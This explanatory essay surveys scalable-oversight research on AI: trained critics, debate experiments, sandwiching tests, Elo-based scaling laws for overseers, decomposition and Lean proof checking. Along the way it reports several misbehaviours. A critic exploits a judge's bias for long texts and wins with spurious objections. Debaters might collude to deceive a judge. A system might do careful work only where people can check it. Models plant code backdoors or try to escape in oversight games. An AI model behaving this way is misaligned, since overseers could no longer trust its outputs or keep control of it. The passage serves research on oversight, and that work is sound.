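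The critic helped only after the researchers limited how much it could write. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favored long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, although some real flaws take longer to explain. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a similar limit had removed the AI models' advantage over practiced human debaters. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, a critic trained in this way will probably learn to exploit the judge.

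Kenton and colleagues also report a less favorable experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton's team suspects this happened because the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells's team to handicap it artificially. This explanation is plausible but untested. Both experiments used AI models as judges, and a critic might exploit different weaknesses in people.

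### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a less informed judge decides which answer is right. If one system claims that a dose is safe, the other gains by exposing the confusion between pounds and kilograms, and the first has to reply. The manager can then concentrate on the point they dispute. She has to recognize which system has answered the other's objection, but she doesn't need to know pharmacology.

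Proponents of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. But the two systems might cooperate to fool the judge, or the false answer might be easier to argue for. A dishonest system might also build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't show which step is wrong. Theorists have proposed more elaborate rules to handle such arguments, but most experiments have used simple debates.

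Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and they often assign it the wrong answer half of the time. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), the AI systems could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. Making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy, whereas making single advisers more persuasive reduced it. But the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so part of it came from debaters quoting evidence. That part wouldn't help an evaluator who already has every document about a superhuman hospital plan and still doesn't understand the plan.

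Later experiments have tested debate on people who start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 507 people and ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, either read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again.

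| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote among several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by the judges' confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate are statistically significant but smaller than they look. Judges who ignored the debate and guessed would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. With roughly 100 people in each condition, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The votes did better, and so did confident judges. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments were that confident. Debate may therefore be more useful for identifying which questions to trust people on than for making everyone reliable.

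Debate did not consistently help AI judges, which would be much cheaper. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Letting AI judges discuss a debate also had mixed effects. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges that were right but outnumbered gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges that were wrong and outnumbered adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This fits Mahran's argument that additional evaluators help only if they can make distinctions the others can't.

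### Testing help on people who aren't experts

Researchers need to know the right answers to test whether a method helps, but the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. One solution is to test it on a task that experts can grade but non-experts can't. Non-experts use the method to judge an AI system's outputs, and experts check their judgments. Researchers call this sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of the two groups. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tests for methods that people might use to evaluate AI safety research.

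An early test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) looked encouraging. People who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were right less often. They may just have talked longer about harder questions. The finding also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise copying the chatbot. That strategy can beat both the person and the chatbot alone without anyone detecting a mistake in the chatbot's reasoning, and it will work less well as AI systems come to know everything the people know.

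Recchia and colleagues then ran a test in which prior knowledge would help less. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The chatbot answered exactly three of the four correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They got 55% of the answers right alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

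Half of the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong.

The overall score doesn't show how often people catch the chatbot's mistakes, which matters most for oversight. Someone who always copies the chatbot can score well without catching any. Each participant had one question that the chatbot had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, though, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no mistake to catch. Judging by their scores, participants also rejected about 100 of the chatbot's 576 right answers. Whether the mistakes they caught justify those rejections depends on how much more harm a false acceptance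 does than a false rejection.

A different test needs no experts, because the researchers already know where the flaws are. Leike suggests taking real AI answers, planting a subtle flaw in some of them, and randomly showing evaluators either the original or the flawed version, with or without assistance. However, an AI assistant might recognize the kind of flaw that people ask AI systems to plant. Planted flaws may also be easier to catch than those that remain after a model is trained on human approval.

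Neither test can show directly that a method will work when no expert exists. Even if a law student with an AI assistant catches the mistakes a judge would catch, a judge with the same assistant might not catch mistakes no lawyer has thought of. The assistant's critiques might rely on concepts that only a superhuman lawyer would understand. Researchers can at least widen the gap in ability between evaluator and system step by step and see how quickly the method gets worse.

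### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this for AI systems that oversee stronger AI systems. They used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system it oversees has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

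With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11. But a system that is 400 points better in general may have a larger or smaller lead at a particular task. Engels and colleagues therefore had models of different strengths play four games, gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, and estimated how these ratings rise with general ability. This gave the following chances for an overseer 400 points behind in general ability:

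| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice that a program contains hidden sabotage | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. In all four games, success generally declined further as the gap grew.

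These estimates already assume that people use a chain of overseers when it helps. A trusted system vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next, and so on. Smaller gaps in strength make each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

The exact percentages aren't predictions about real AI systems. The players were language models told to deceive or to escape, no people took part, and many of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a person. More hopefully, on one set of questions, more capable models were better judges in debates but no better at misleading judges as debaters. Still, a method that works for a small gap in ability may not work equally well for a large one.

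### Judging the parts instead of the whole

Decomposition breaks a question that is too hard to answer into smaller ones. An administrator who can't tell whether a hospital plan is good may be able to tell whether its budget adds up and whether every night shift has enough nurses. If a smaller question is still too hard, she breaks it up again. Someone then combines the answers into a verdict on the whole plan.

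AI systems can help with the smaller questions. In Leike's version, developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge reliably, such as confirming a bug that a test exposes. People then use this assistant to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those judgments, and repeat the process with still harder tasks. Leike points out that it soon becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant, because it is doing work that people can't check directly. A system might also learn which tasks people can check and do careful work only on those.

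Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgment, such as how much we can infer about a new model from an experiment on a weaker one. They add that most existing proposals assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Decomposition is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

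The other problem is how to combine the answers. Suppose a plan is good only if 20 parts are all good, and the evaluator's verdict on each part is right 95% of the time. If her errors are independent, all 20 verdicts are right only 36% of the time. If her errors all come from the same misunderstanding, so that she is either right or wrong about every part, all 20 are right 95% of the time. To know how far to trust her overall verdict, she needs to know how her errors are related as well as how accurate she is on each part.

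When several studies support the same conclusion, shared errors do harm instead, as with the ten studies that all relied on one theory. Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal the connection. For example, three studies might each be wrong half of the time, with the number of wrong ones always odd and every possible combination equally likely. If one study is wrong, the chance that any particular other study is wrong is still half, so every pair looks independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent.

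Relying on less evidence is one way to make this easier. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. If it picked the most important existing studies instead, people would have to trust its choice. A second AI system would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People could then examine the new studies closely, though these would repeat any mistake that ran through the original research.

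### Proofs that a machine can check

Decomposition works almost perfectly for formal proofs. The author writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before it, so nobody has to understand the proof, however long or strange. But someone still has to judge whether the formal theorem states what the mathematician meant, because the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

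*FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a word problem about converting between made-up units called ligs, lags and lugs. The problem asks for a proof that 63 ligs equal 80 lugs, but the formal version states that 80 times the value of a lug equals 63, and leaves out the ligs. Lean reports no error because the statement is well formed, even though it doesn't match the original problem.

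Experts often miss such mismatches. Lu and colleagues gave Lean experts 80 competition-style problems, each with a formal version that either matched or had a planted mistake, such as a changed number or a missing condition. The two kinds were balanced, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The experts averaged about 80% correct and agreed with one another only moderately. (The paper mentions four experts but lists scores for three.) They took about three hours, or a little over two minutes per problem, and might have done better with more time.

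In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. Mathematicians still have to follow the arguments for those results, but when a result has a Lean proof, they need to check only its statement and the definitions it relies on, which is usually far less work.

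It is not a trivial amount, though. Suppose 500 of the manuscripts had formal proofs and 10 of those proved something other than what the manuscript claimed. An expert who was right 80% of the time on both kinds would catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly object to 98 of the other 490. Colleagues could clear up most of the wrong objections by going through the statements with her, but nobody would have a reason to look again at the two she missed. A statement in advanced mathematics can also rest on many layers of definitions, so a mismatch may be harder to see than in a competition problem. But mathematicians would probably spend much longer than two minutes on a result they cared about.
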